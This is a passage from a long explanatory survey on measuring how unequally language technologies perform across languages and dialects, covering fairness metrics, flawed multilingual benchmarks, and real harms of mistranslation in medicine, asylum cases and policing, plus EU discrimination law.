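| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ ∣*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ∣ / (2*n*²*s̄*) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Speaker-weighted score | Σ *p* · *s* | 83 | 78 |

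System A wins on the speaker-weighted score and System B on everything else.

The gap to the best language measures, in points, how far results depart from the goal of equality. Many studies use English as the reference instead, which hides part of the gap when another language scores higher, as in the comprehension test by Moskvina and colleagues. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) also describes the transfer gap, the average difference between the language used to train a system for a task and all the others. If the training language is language 1, the transfer gap is 20 points for A and 10 for B.

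The ratio of scores expresses the inequality between two languages as a proportion. The ratio of error rates compares how often users get a wrong answer, so it is more sensitive when scores are high. If a system scores 99 in one language and 96 in another, the ratio of scores is 0.97, which looks nearly equal, but users of the second language get four times as many wrong answers. Speech researchers usually start from error rates. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a measure that divides the largest gap by a reference error rate. If the reference is the best language, this measure equals the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest, minus 1.

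### The worst-language score

The worst-language score comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair arrangement is one that does the most for those who are worst off. Choudhury and Deshpande apply it to the choice between multilingual models and derive it from two principles. Under the Pareto principle, a system is better if it does at least as well in every language. This principle cannot rank the two systems in the example, because A is better in three languages and B in one. The least difference principle applies when two systems differ in only two languages. The better system is then the one that brings those two scores closer together by raising the lower and reducing the higher. Combined with some consistency conditions, the two principles imply that the best system is the one with the highest worst-language score.

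This argument depends on the least difference principle, which sets no limit on how much accuracy other languages can lose to help the worst-served one. Under that principle, lowering language 1 from 90 to 57 would be justified if it raised language 4 from 55 to 56. Choudhury and Deshpande also give a reason to choose B that does not depend on valuing equality. A provider may not know who its future users will be, and whatever languages they speak, B will answer at least 68% of their questions correctly, while A guarantees only 55%.

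In real results too, the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. On TyDiQA, a set of questions in typologically diverse languages, the model XLM-R had a higher average than the translation encoder MMTE (65.1 against 58.1) but a lower score in its worst language (31.9 against 49.9). Researchers normally report the average, and Choudhury and Deshpande ask them to explain why. They also advise checking whether an unusually low score comes from an unreliable test set, since one bad test set can decide the ranking.

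### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. It is the average difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice their mean. For System A, the six differences between languages (10, 15, 35, 5, 25 and 20) add up to 110. The formula counts each pair twice, so the coefficient is 220 / (2 · 16 · 75), or 0.09. A coefficient of 0 means that all languages score the same, and it approaches 1 if only one of many languages scores above 0.

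Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the coefficient for comparing languages. They prefer it to the range and the standard deviation, which depend on the scale of the scores and react strongly to outliers. They list six properties that it has:

- Moving performance from a strong language to a weak one lowers it.
- Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves it unchanged.
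- Adding the same number of points to every score lowers it.
- Combining two identical sets of scores leaves it unchanged.
- It becomes very high if one language pulls infinitely far ahead.
- Adding languages with a score of zero raises it.

Some of these properties suit incomes better than test scores. Accuracy, unlike income, has an upper limit of 100. If all scores lie between 55 and 90, as System A's do, the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.12. A value of 0.09 is therefore high for a system with scores in this range, although it would be very low for a country's incomes. The second property means that a system with half of A's score in every language would count as equally fair.

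The last property largely explains what Khanuja and colleagues found for India. For 22 official Indian languages and English, they report an average coefficient of about 0.76, and 0.83 for question answering. But only four of the 23 languages had a question answering test, and the rest evidently counted as zero. Even if the four had scored the same, the coefficient would have been 19/23, or 0.83. It therefore shows how few languages researchers can test, which is a real inequality, but gives almost no information about how unequally the models answer. The missing tests also explain why the coefficient hardly changed from one model to another, which Khanuja and colleagues interpret as a lack of progress towards equality.

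### Utility weighted by speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, ask how much of the world's demand for a technology is met. They define the utility *u* of a system in a language as its performance divided by the best possible performance. The demand *d* for a language with *N* speakers depends on an exponent τ:

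*d*ₗ = *N*ₗ^τ / Σ *N*^τ

*M*_τ = Σ *d*ₗ · *u*ₗ

Every speaker counts equally when τ = 1, and every language counts equally when τ = 0. In the example, *M*₁ is 0.83 for A and 0.78 for B, while *M*₀ is 0.75 for A and 0.745 for B. A scores higher at every value of τ between 0 and 1 because its total advantage in three languages exceeds its disadvantage in the fourth. Counting languages equally is therefore not enough to protect a small language.

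The exponent τ also changes which languages developers should work on next. At τ = 1, Blasi and colleagues put populous languages such as Mandarin and Hindi first. At intermediate values, priority shifts to languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor language technology, and near 0 it shifts to very small languages such as North Sámi. In practice, the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of publications about it better than the number of speakers did.

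Blasi and colleagues warn that test performance may not correspond evenly to benefit for users. For question answering, they measure utility by the F score. For translation, they divide BLEU by 70, the score of a system that translates between Serbian and Croatian, two very similar languages. They use the same divisor for every language, so it does not remove BLEU's penalty on inflected words.

### What each choice values

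Suppose the users in the example ask 10,000 questions, in proportion to their numbers. System A answers 8,300 correctly and System B 7,800. B answers 65 more questions correctly for speakers of language 4, but 565 fewer for everyone else combined. A provider that wants to help as many people as possible should choose A, unless a wrong answer does at least about nine times as much harm in language 4 as in the others. That could be true if only speakers of the other languages can easily check an answer elsewhere. A provider that gives priority to the worst-served users, or does not want any language to fall far behind, should choose B.

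A provider that can detect the language of a question has a third option, which is to use A for languages 1 to 3 and B for language 4. The scores are then 90, 80, 75 and 68. This combination is at least as good as B in every language, and its speaker-weighted score is 84. But its largest gap is 22 points (14 for B), its ratio of scores is 0.76 (0.83 for B) and its Gini coefficient is 0.06 (0.04 for B). B looks fairer on all three measures, even though choosing it over the combination would make 95% of users worse off and nobody better off. A provider should therefore never rely on a gap, a ratio or a Gini coefficient without also looking at the scores.

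### Measures used in 2025 and 2026

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of language models still give a table of scores by language and an unweighted average. Some add the difference from English or a Gini coefficient. A few use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Another measure, Sen welfare, multiplies the average score by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it increases with both the average and equality. It is 68.1 for System A, 71.6 for System B and 73.8 for the combination of the two. In this example, using it avoids the mistake of ranking B above a combination that is better for nearly everyone.

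Uppadhyay and colleagues object that a model can have a low Gini coefficient and still have a large gap between its best and worst languages. Among the seven models they tested, even the one with the lowest coefficient had an average gap of about a third of its mean score.

The Gini coefficient is more common in research on tokenizers, where it measures how unequal token counts are. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, use it as their main measure of fairness because users pay by the token. *Apertus* (2025) describes using it to select the tokenizer for a released model, and the evaluation software *TokEval* (2026) includes it. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) combines it with the token premium and the compression rate. The compression rate is needed because doubling every language's token count would leave the premium and the Gini coefficient unchanged.

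Some audits use a threshold. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which examines hidden statistical marks that identify AI-written text, counts the languages in which performance is below 0.8 times that of the best language. The factor of 0.8 comes from discrimination law. In the invented example, language 4 falls below System A's threshold of 72, but no language falls below System B's threshold of 65.6.

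*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) proposes the performance realisation ratio, which divides a model's score by the score a typical model would get in the same language and task. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but it can make poor service look fair. If typical models scored 88, 78, 73 and 54 in the four languages, System A's ratios would all be about 1.02, which would hide its 35-point gap.

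Speaker-weighted utility is less common in these recent studies, but an earlier leaderboard, *GlobalBench* (2023), reports it together with the Gini coefficient. Reporting both is sensible because the Gini coefficient measures how unequal performance is but not how good it is, while a high speaker-weighted utility can hide poor performance in languages with few speakers.

### Unfairness within a language

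A system's average score for Swahili or Arabic can hide differences between groups of speakers. Group fairness requires the system to work equally well for these groups, whether they differ in dialect, age or gender.

Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) tested this for spoken questions in *SD-QA*. They hired 255 native speakers of 24 varieties of Arabic, Bengali, English, Korean and Swahili to read questions aloud, and collected more than 68,000 recordings. Google's speech recognition turned the recordings into text, and a system based on multilingual BERT answered the questions. Speakers of every variety of a language read the same questions, so the questions' grammar and difficulty can't explain differences in results between varieties.

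The table shows F1 for the task of finding a short answer in a passage.

| Language | Varieties | Written questions | Spoken questions, average | Best variety minus worst | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | 37.3 | 33.3 | 4.8 | 0.078 |
| Arabic | 7 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 6.5 | 0.076 |
| Bengali | 2 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 0.9 | 0.047 |
| Korean | 2 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 1.1 | 0.040 |
| Swahili | 2 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 1.8 | 0.090 |

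In Swahili, speech recognition got 32.6% of words wrong for Kenyan speakers and 42.3% for Tanzanian speakers. (The paper's text gives higher figures than its table, but the ratio between the two groups is the same.) The gap in question answering was much smaller, with an F1 of 44.1 for Kenyans and 42.3 for Tanzanians. Using speech instead of text lowered both groups' scores far more, since the system scored 57.1 on the written questions. A test of fairness between dialects would miss this loss because it affects both groups.

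Better transcription did not always lead to better answers. Algerian speakers had the highest word error rate of the seven Arabic groups but the best F1, 51.3, the same score as for written questions.

The unfairness score in the last column is the generalized entropy index. If *n* interactions bring benefits *b*₁ to *b*ₙ with a mean of μ, it is

*E* = (1/2*n*) Σ [(*b*ᵢ/μ)² − 1]

The generalized entropy index with α = 2 equals half the squared coefficient of variation of the benefits people receive, and it is 0 if everyone benefits equally. Faisal and colleagues use F1 as the benefit. An advantage of the index is that it splits exactly into inequality within and between groups.

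Faisal and colleagues attribute Swahili's high score to the difference between Kenyan and Tanzanian speakers, but their F1 figures do not support this. For two equally large groups with averages of 44.1 and 42.3, the between-group part of the index is only about 0.0002. Nearly all of Swahili's 0.090 must come from differences within each group, such as differences in question difficulty. A researcher who wants to know whether a system disadvantages a dialect should therefore report the between-group part separately.

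The study averages about 11 speakers per variety, so one unusual voice can affect a result. All the Kenyan speakers of English and Jordanian speakers of Arabic were between 18 and 30, so age may explain some of the apparent effect of dialect. The speakers also read prepared questions, and people asking their own would choose different words and sometimes different word endings.

### The same questions, correctly translated

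To compare languages, a researcher needs the same questions in each one. Otherwise, a gap in performance may only mean that one language got harder questions. Translated questions, however, may not be phrased the way speakers would ask them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which proposes an audit method for content moderation, recommends parallel test cases that native speakers have written or checked.

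Test sets need checking even when professionals have translated them. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Most of this gap came from errors in the scoring and in the questions. The scoring program misread French numbers such as 2.000, which means two thousand, and fixing this raised the French score by about 10 points. Correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4 points. The corrections also raised the English score by 2 points, which left a gap of 1.2 points.

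Some small translation errors reversed the meaning of a question. A German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, where the English asked how many were not. In Bengali, some models wrote correct answers in Bengali digits, which the scoring program did not recognise.

The corrected gap may be too small, however. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This removes translation errors, but it may also remove wording that is correct but hard for models to understand. The corrected test is also so easy that GPT-5 missed only one question in English and four in French. Its error rate is therefore four times as high in French, but the difference is only three questions.

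Translation errors account for a smaller but still substantial part of the gap between languages in a larger study of AI agents. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents the same tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. The agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in the other languages. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to faulty grading. Only 6.4% of task-language combinations had a translation problem, but because the gap is small, a few broken tasks can account for a third of it.

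In the cases it had to decide, the language model that graded the agents' texts agreed with human verdicts least in Turkish (a kappa of 0.886, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most in English and Chinese (0.971). An audit should report such figures for each language, because a grader that is less reliable in one language can create or hide a gap between languages.

### Gaps that arise by chance

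Even when a system serves all languages equally well, the measured gap between the best and worst is positive because some languages score lower by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports simulations of a system with a 10% error rate in every language. With ten languages, the expected gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 with 400. The expected gap also grows with the number of languages or varieties compared, so directly comparing the range across 11 English varieties in the SD-QA study with the range across two Swahili varieties would be misleading.

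A permutation test can check whether a gap between languages could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the right and wrong answers among the languages many times, keeping the number of cases per language fixed, and records the gap each time. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. When every language has the same questions, the researcher can shuffle within each question, which also accounts for some questions being harder than others. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, fails here. It repeatedly draws new samples from the results and recalculates the gap, but because the gap can never be negative, the resulting interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations.

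Suppose each language in the invented example had 100 questions. If System B served all four languages equally well, with the same average error rate, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points, and a gap of 16 or more in about one test in 20. B's gap of 14 is therefore not statistically significant, while A's gap of 35 clearly is. B's advantage on language 4, the worst-served language, is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap (45 to 64 for A and 58 to 76 for B).

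The same paper estimates how many cases an audit needs. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. The audit needs this many cases separately for every task and every type of error it compares.

### Controls for data and script

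A gap between languages that is too large for chance may still have nothing to do with inflection, because the test itself may be badly translated. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models on 15 multilingual benchmarks with up to 63 languages. They found that different models tended to rank the languages in the same order and that languages with more resources did better, and they concluded that the gaps are systematic. Agreement between models rules out random noise, but a badly translated test can also make models agree. Nearly every model that Peter and colleagues tested did badly on the uncorrected French questions in a benchmark that Uppadhyay and colleagues also used.

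To find what explains the gaps, Uppadhyay and colleagues began with this model:

score = μ + τₜ + αₗ + *u*ₘ + ε

Here μ is a constant, τₜ, αₗ and *u*ₘ are the effects of the benchmark, language and language model, and ε is noise. The typical size of αₗ was 7.8 percentage points on knowledge questions and 8.8 on reasoning. Adding script, language family, resource class and distance from English to the equation shrank αₗ. These features explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge questions and 92% on reasoning. Some of that may be automatic, since a statistical model with many families and scripts can fit a few dozen languages closely.

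The analysis also included fertility but did not measure inflection, so any effect of inflection would be attributed partly to language family, partly to distance from English and partly to fertility. A researcher could test for this effect by adding MATTR, which Hirak and colleagues used in their translation regressions, and by choosing languages whose inflection is not correlated with their script or amount of data.

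The sample should include languages with little inflection, because they can have problems of their own. In the study by Caciolai and colleagues, linguists read the agents' work and traced the most consequential unwanted actions to Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian. The English instructions used articles and plural endings to show which items the agent should change, and the translations lost these markers.

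## What translation and answering errors do in medicine, asylum and policing

The number of people a performance gap harms depends on how often errors occur, how serious they are, whether users notice them, and what help users would otherwise have had. In an invented example, a hospital gives machine-translated instructions to 1,000 patients in each of two languages. In the first language, 10% of the translations contain an error, a fifth of those errors are dangerous, and half of the patients affected by a dangerous error notice it, so 10 patients don't. In the second language, 30% contain an error, half of those errors are dangerous, and only one in ten of the patients affected notices, so 135 don't. The second language has three times the error rate but more than 13 times as many patients with a dangerous error they haven't noticed.

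Medical studies usually count errors and rate their severity, but rarely track what patients do next. Reports on asylum and policing describe harm that happened, but not how often it happens.

### Discharge instructions

American hospitals give departing patients written instructions on medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into four languages. Other translators then rated each translation without knowing whether a person or the software had produced it. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. The table shows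 how many sections and how many whole sets contained such an error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A family receives every section, so a low error rate per section can still mean a considerable risk. The professional translations also contained serious errors, especially in Chinese.

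Some machine translation errors are easier to notice than others. A parent who reads that surgery may cause "changes in poetry", where the original had "changes in sensation", will probably ask what it means. Another translation kept the heading for a child who feels unwell but left out the instruction to take rescue medicine, and a parent could not tell from the translation that a sentence was missing.

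Inflection does not explain these results. Chinese and Vietnamese have almost none, yet about half of their sections contained a clinically impactful error. Spanish did best, although it has many more verb forms than English. Somali is richly inflected, but it also has little translated text, and the vendor offered no way to train the Somali system further on the hospital's documents. Martos and colleagues point to scarce data and differences in sentence structure. Their examples are omissions and wrong words, but the examples are given in English, where a wrong Somali ending would be hard to see.

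Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, found similarly uneven results with GPT-4o. It translated 20 texts into six languages, and 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the results from 1 to 5. Its overall quality score was 2.4 in Armenian, compared with 3.6 for professional translators, and 3.6 in Bengali, compared with 3.5 for the professionals. It also did badly in Somali and somewhat worse than the professionals in Arabic and Chinese. The researchers attribute the Armenian and Somali results mainly to a scarcity of text in those languages. But they note that Bengali is also considered underrepresented, so a provider can't predict quality from the amount of text alone.

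Armenian also came last in an older study, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021). Twenty bilingual volunteers judged Google's translations of 20 common instructions. They found that the meaning was preserved in 94% of judgements for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Korean did as well as Chinese even though it is agglutinative. Only two volunteers judged the Armenian translations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%.

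An English instruction to take ibuprofen for pain was translated into Armenian as an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile." Few patients would act on such an absurd error. In a Chinese translation of an instruction about Coumadin, a blood thinner, patients were told that their "soybean" level was too high and that they should take no more soybean. A patient who followed this translation could give up soybeans and keep taking the drug.

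Russian is a better test of inflection than Armenian or Somali because it is richly inflected and plenty of text is available in it. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to a review by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), *Beyond translation*. At most 6% of the full sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

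Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower Russian accuracy to the long and unusual sentences that clinicians write. The Spanish and Chinese translations apparently started from the same sentences, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Inflection could have contributed, but per-sentence accuracy does not distinguish errors in endings from errors in medical terms or word order. *ChatGPT May Improve Access to Language-Concordant Care* found a different ranking. Most of ChatGPT's translations of patient materials into Spanish and Russian were clinically usable, but those into Mandarin were not.

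Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, had six systems translate two invented medical summaries into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. They interpret the higher Arabic scores for the more complex summary as a possible "morphological advantage", but two texts are too few to show that rich morphology helped. The translation agency had also used AI tools to draft the Arabic reference, which may be why the machine translations matched it.

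Medical terms and abbreviations are a better-documented source of danger than word endings. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on translating four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot made potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese versions, in abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. ChatGPT-4 made none in its 12 translations, but a tool that makes a harmful error in one translation out of ten would have a 28% chance of the same result.

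Fluent text makes such errors harder to notice. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations. The raters generally found the text readable, but there were potentially harmful errors.

### What patients get without machine translation

Studies usually compare machine translation with professional translation, but many patients get neither. Elaine Khoong, a co-author of the study that included Russian, cites research in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, she therefore argues for weighing the risk of a wrong translation against the risk of English-only instructions.

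This argument is strong for Spanish, where machine translation made about as many serious errors per section as professional translators did, but much weaker for Somali. Parents who can't read an English page know they need help and can show it to someone who reads English, but if they're given a faulty Somali page, they may see no reason to ask.

A professional can also correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, this took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for a full translation. Raters judged the corrected texts as good overall as professional translations in Arabic, Chinese and Somali, and better in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. The time saved varied by language. Armenian translators saved less than two minutes, probably because the draft needed so much correction. Somali translators may have trusted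 a poor draft too much. They took only 3.9 minutes instead of 21, and their corrected texts scored below professional translations for completeness and fluency.

There is less chance to correct a translation error in conversation, because a doctor who speaks only English hears fluent English and has to respond at once. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, a small study of real clinic visits, found that clinically significant errors were common when the app translated speech.

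### Answers to health questions

A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually has no professional checking the reply. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in four languages and counted the answers that contradicted an expert's. There were 11 in English, 29 in Spanish, 66 in Chinese and 111 in Hindi. The Hindi contradictions made up about 5% of answers, ten times the English rate. Chinese, which has almost no inflection, had six times as many as English. The exact ratios are uncertain because GPT-3.5 also classified the answers, and human experts agreed with its classifications less often in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish.

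The strongest recent models have much smaller gaps between languages. *HealMed* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 medical tasks in nine languages. Medical experts checked and corrected the translations. On tasks with fixed answers, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more data. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the difference was 26.8 points. Across all 14 models, the average loss compared with English was 5.9 points in Thai, 6.1 in Japanese, 6.5 in Chinese, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

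Ten of the models also wrote answers in their own words, and another language model rated these answers for completeness, agreement with the reference and medical consensus, appropriateness and safety. It scored 10% of the English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu ones. In Zulu, 64% of the answers had problems with medical terms, 31% were partly or wholly in the wrong language, and 22.5% received a low safety score. A user would notice the wrong language at once but might miss a wrong term. Eight of the ten models were open or specialised medical models, so these percentages do not show how the best systems perform. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in the three languages with less data than it did in the other six.

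Scarce data is a better-supported explanation for the losses than inflection, although the study grouped languages by the amount of data and did not test inflection separately. Swahili and Zulu are richly inflected and lost more than Thai and Chinese, which are not. But Japanese adds many endings to its verbs and lost no more than Chinese, and Zulu lost almost twice as much as Swahili despite their similar grammar. The small gaps of the commercial models also suggest that a well-trained model can handle rich inflection.

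*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for languages including Basque and Kazakh, both agglutinative. It attributes the gap to the small share of these languages in training text, and reports that giving the model relevant passages in English and the user's language can make up for it. This fits the explanation, but the passages could also help a model that has trouble with word endings.

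### Health questions in Hausa

In northern Nigeria, where internet access is unreliable, people may depend on small language models that run on a local computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, in English and Hausa on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers compared the answers with Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2, a partial one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and a harmful one −1. The average score was 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa.

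In the first set of ratings, 5% of the English answers and 38% of the Hausa answers were rated harmful. The two raters often disagreed about harm, mostly over whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency was harmful or merely useless. After Oladimeji and colleagues settled these cases with a fixed rule, the Hausa figure fell to 25%.

In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard treatment takes six months, and stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs. Someone who has to ask this question is unlikely to recognise a fluent wrong answer. Other failures were obvious, such as Llama 3.1 answering a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

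Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with the small models, not Hausa, because a commercial Gemini model averaged 1.75 in Hausa. This is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it, since the published averages and the total of 128 answers imply that Gemini answered only the four tuberculosis questions in each language. The *HealMed* results for Swahili and Zulu are better evidence that the choice of model matters. Neither study separates the effect of inflection from that of data.

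### Asylum statements

In an asylum case, a translation error can do harm even if the main story is translated correctly. Officials compare the written application with what the applicant says in interviews, and a mismatch can make a true account look false. Statements are also long. If a system translated 99% of sentences correctly and its errors were independent, a 100-sentence statement would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

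The case most closely related to inflection is that of a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. Deck reports in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* that a US court denied her claim because she said in her interviews that she had been alone during a certain event, while her written statement seemed to mention other people. In 2020, the translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents and traced the discrepancy to an automatic translation tool. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes what is apparently the same case and says the tool had changed every "I" to "we".

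Pashto verbs have different endings for "I" and "we", as in *likəm* "I write" and *liku* "we write", and speakers often leave out the pronoun. A system that misread the endings could produce this error. It could also have mistranslated a pronoun, and without the original sentences and the tool's output, nobody can tell which happened. Pashto also has far less digital text than English. The accounts do support the claim that the procedure was poor, since nobody compared the translation with the original before the court relied on it. The accounts come from translators, and Respond Crisis Translation itself provides human translation for asylum seekers.

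Another case involved Spanish, which has plenty of data. A woman fleeing an abusive father called him *mi jefe*, which is colloquial for "my father" but literally means "my boss". According to Futurism's *Language Barrier*, an app translated it literally, and her application failed. The error probably came from dialect or idiom rather than morphology, because the endings are the same in both meanings. It matters legally because it turns abuse within a family into a dispute with an employer.

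Nobody knows how common such cases are. One translator told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on, according to The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023). This is one person's estimate, and people may be more likely to contact a crisis translator when something has already gone wrong, so it can't be used as an error rate for asylum cases in general. Apps can also fail without mistranslating anything. In one case in the same article, lawyers missed a crucial detail of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

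Applicants have difficulty noticing errors. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that mistakes easily go uncaught because the person speaks only one language. An applicant may first learn of an error when an official asks about a contradiction, and may not know that a machine caused it.

Officials use these tools too. An internal manual of the US immigration service tells officers to translate refugees' social media posts with free online services and gives step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The refugees do not see these translations. The International Refugee Assistance Project obtained the manual through a public records request and shared it with ProPublica.

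### The 2017 arrest in Israel

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with a one-word greeting in Arabic. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before police arrested him. Police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). They neither confirmed nor denied the details in Haaretz.

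The best-supported explanation for the arrest is poor procedure. Any Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds, but the police did not consult one. The worker had no chance to notice the error, because he had written in Arabic and had no reason to read the Hebrew version.

The cause of the mistranslation is less clear. The word was يصبحهم (*yṣabbiḥhum*), roughly "may He [God] give them a good morning". Commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log discussed several explanations under the post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017).

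| Explanation | Meaning that results | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system replaced one letter and read يذبحهم | "slaughter them" | The translations were "attack" and "hurt", which are milder |
| The system dropped one letter and read يصبهم | "hurt them" or "afflict them" | It fits the English translation, but nobody tested it |
| The system chose a rare dictionary meaning of the correct word | "attack them in the morning" | Everyday Arabic does not use the word this way |

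None of these explanations is confirmed. Several readers also pointed out that the greeting is colloquial, so formal Arabic text may have given the system few examples of it. Inflection could have made this worse, because the word combines a verb with a prefix for "he" and an ending for "them", and each combination is rarer than the verb. The evidence supports dialect somewhat better than inflection as an explanation, but no test separates their effects.

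This arrest helped to motivate the MORPHEUS tests of altered word endings, but the worker had used a normal form of his own dialect, with no mistake in the endings.

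## When unequal performance counts as discrimination in law

Tests can show that a system performs worse for Turkish speakers, but the difference is not necessarily unfair, and an unfair difference is not necessarily unlawful. Fairness depends on the harm and on what the provider could have done about it, while legality depends on local law. A practice can also be unlawful when performance is equal. For example, American hospitals must have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts, so a hospital that skips the review breaks the rule even if the translation is perfect.

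### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. An office would discriminate directly if it programmed its chatbot to withhold information from people with Turkish names. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, does not require a discriminatory motive. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

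Providers normally use the same model for everyone, so a gap between languages is rarely direct discrimination. It is harder to say whether the gap is indirect discrimination.

### A chatbot that answers worse in Turkish

In a hypothetical example, a city's benefits office in the EU runs a chatbot that answers questions about social benefits in German and Turkish. An audit finds that 95% of its German answers and 80% of its Turkish answers are correct. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers social benefits, so a resident of Turkish origin could bring a claim even though nobody intended the difference.

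The claimant needs a protected ground, and the directive covers ethnic origin but not language. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated language as one of several elements of ethnic origin and held that a single criterion, such as the country of birth in that case, does not establish it. The disadvantage must also fall on a particular ethnic group. Nearly everyone who uses the Turkish version probably has family roots in Turkey, so the link between language and ethnic origin is strong here. It would be much weaker for an English version, whose users come from all over the world, or for people who write German with the wrong endings.

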